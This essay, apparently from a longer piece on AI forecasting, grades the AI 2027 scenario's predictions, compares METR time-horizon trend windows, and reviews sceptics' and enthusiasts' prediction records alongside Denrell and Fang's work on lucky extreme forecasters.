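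The time-horizon grade depended on which prediction the graders used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The overall grade also depended on weighting. The individual predictions averaged 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead and got a lower figure.

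AI Futures Project judged its own predictions strictly on at least one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. Its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its original assumption for early 2025, so the speed-up seemed hardly to have grown when measured against that original figure. But it had since decided that the original figure was too high, because METR had found that programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

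Later in 2026 they raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a rough summary. This time they left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the higher grade doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up. The scenario was also clearly wrong about one qualitative development in mid-2026, since China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

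A pace of 65% means that *AI 2027* predicted too much change, unlike the forecasters in the benchmark contests. But someone who had expected 30% of its pace would have been just as wrong in the other direction. The scenario was also faster than any of its authors' median forecasts. Lifland, for example, expected a superhuman coder in mid-2030, which by a simple calculation from April 2025 would have required only about 37% of the scenario's pace. The 65% grade therefore doesn't show that the authors' probabilities were too high.

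Kokotajlo has since become slightly more confident in an early date because his estimates from time horizons, revenue and the speed-up in coding nearly agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three and the update acknowledges that its authors may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

### Choosing where a trend begins

A forecaster who avoids theory and only extends METR's trend still has to choose which years to include. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, depending on where the data start. The table extends each trend from 320 minutes, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

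| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

All three rows are experience-led forecasts from the same measurements. The longest window has the most data and is less sensitive to one unusual model. The shortest window is better if something changed in 2024. METR had earlier suggested that companies had begun training models to act on their own over many steps, which might explain the faster growth. That could be a lasting change or a one-time gain, and a forecaster needs a view about the causes to decide which.

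Events in early 2026 favoured the shorter windows. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The 89-day trend would have reached 16 hours in mid-April, and the 196-day trend around the start of October. One model is weak evidence, however, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR had also corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

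### The sceptics' records

Sceptics who argue from theory deserve the same checks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. That claim has no date or test attached, so events can't easily refute it, but he has also made more specific claims.

In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023, chatbots trained on text were correctly answering questions about situations like this. His prediction followed from his theory that physical common sense requires something like sight, and it was wrong. He can still argue that the chatbots' grasp of the physical world is shallow, but that claim would need a new test.

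LeCun also offered a mathematical argument that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n words is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate e of one in a thousand per word, LeCun's formula (1 − e)^n gives a 37% chance that a 1,000-word answer is right and about a 0.005% chance for 10,000 words. The formula is correct if its assumptions hold, but it sets no lower limit on e. Half of all answers are right at a length of about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles that length. METR's 50% horizon rose about 91-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If horizons grow in proportion to n, either the effective error rate fell by about 99% or the models learned to correct their mistakes. Either would undermine LeCun's conclusion that this way of generating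 text can't be fixed.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is another prominent critic of deep learning. His 2022 claim that it was "hitting a wall" was too vague to score, because he didn't name a measure that would stop rising. He has also publicised many questions that a then-current model got wrong. Later models often answered them correctly, but he could reply that they still made mistakes of the same kind.

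Marcus made a more precise prediction about 2025. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on ten tasks for a bet that ends in 2027, including following the plot of a new film and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025. He seems to have been right, since several of the tasks require prize-winning work or near-perfect reliability. But many people who expect rapid progress would have made the same prediction, so his success is only weak evidence for his theory over theirs.

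The same review also lists failed predictions by enthusiasts. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the review rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, but none did. In their specific failed predictions, sceptics tended to claim that a method could never do something, while enthusiasts tended to claim that it would do something very soon.

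### When a correct long shot is a bad sign

People often judge forecasters by their most striking success, which can favor the worse forecasters. Someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may have done so because she makes extreme predictions all the time. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang derived this result from a mathematical model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

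In a simplified model, yearly AI progress, measured as the difference from its average, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster sees a clue equal to the true figure plus random error with the same standard deviation. Half of the variation in the clues is noise, so the best forecast is half the clue. A careful forecaster predicts that amount, while a bold one predicts the full clue. Over many years, the careful forecaster's average squared error is 0.5 and the bold one's is 1.

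Suppose progress in one year is 3 standard deviations above average. The bold forecaster had a 38% chance of predicting it to within half a standard deviation, and the careful one had a 2.3% chance. If the two types are equally common, a person who got that year right is about 17 times as likely to be bold as careful, even though bold forecasters are worse overall.

The result depends on how often extreme years occur. If the standard deviation of progress were 3, the best forecast would be nine-tenths of the clue. The bold forecaster would still have an average squared error of 1, but someone who kept halving every clue would have an average squared error of 2.5. Denrell and Fang's finding is therefore a reason to check the rest of a forecaster's record rather than to assume that everyone who expected fast AI progress was lucky.

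Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, and lists some misses. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the US to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that hadn't happened. A post with many separate predictions is better evidence than one lucky hit, but readers found this post because it had done well, and few people look up the 2021 scenarios that failed. *AI 2027* avoids this selection effect because it was famous before anyone could know how its predictions would turn out.
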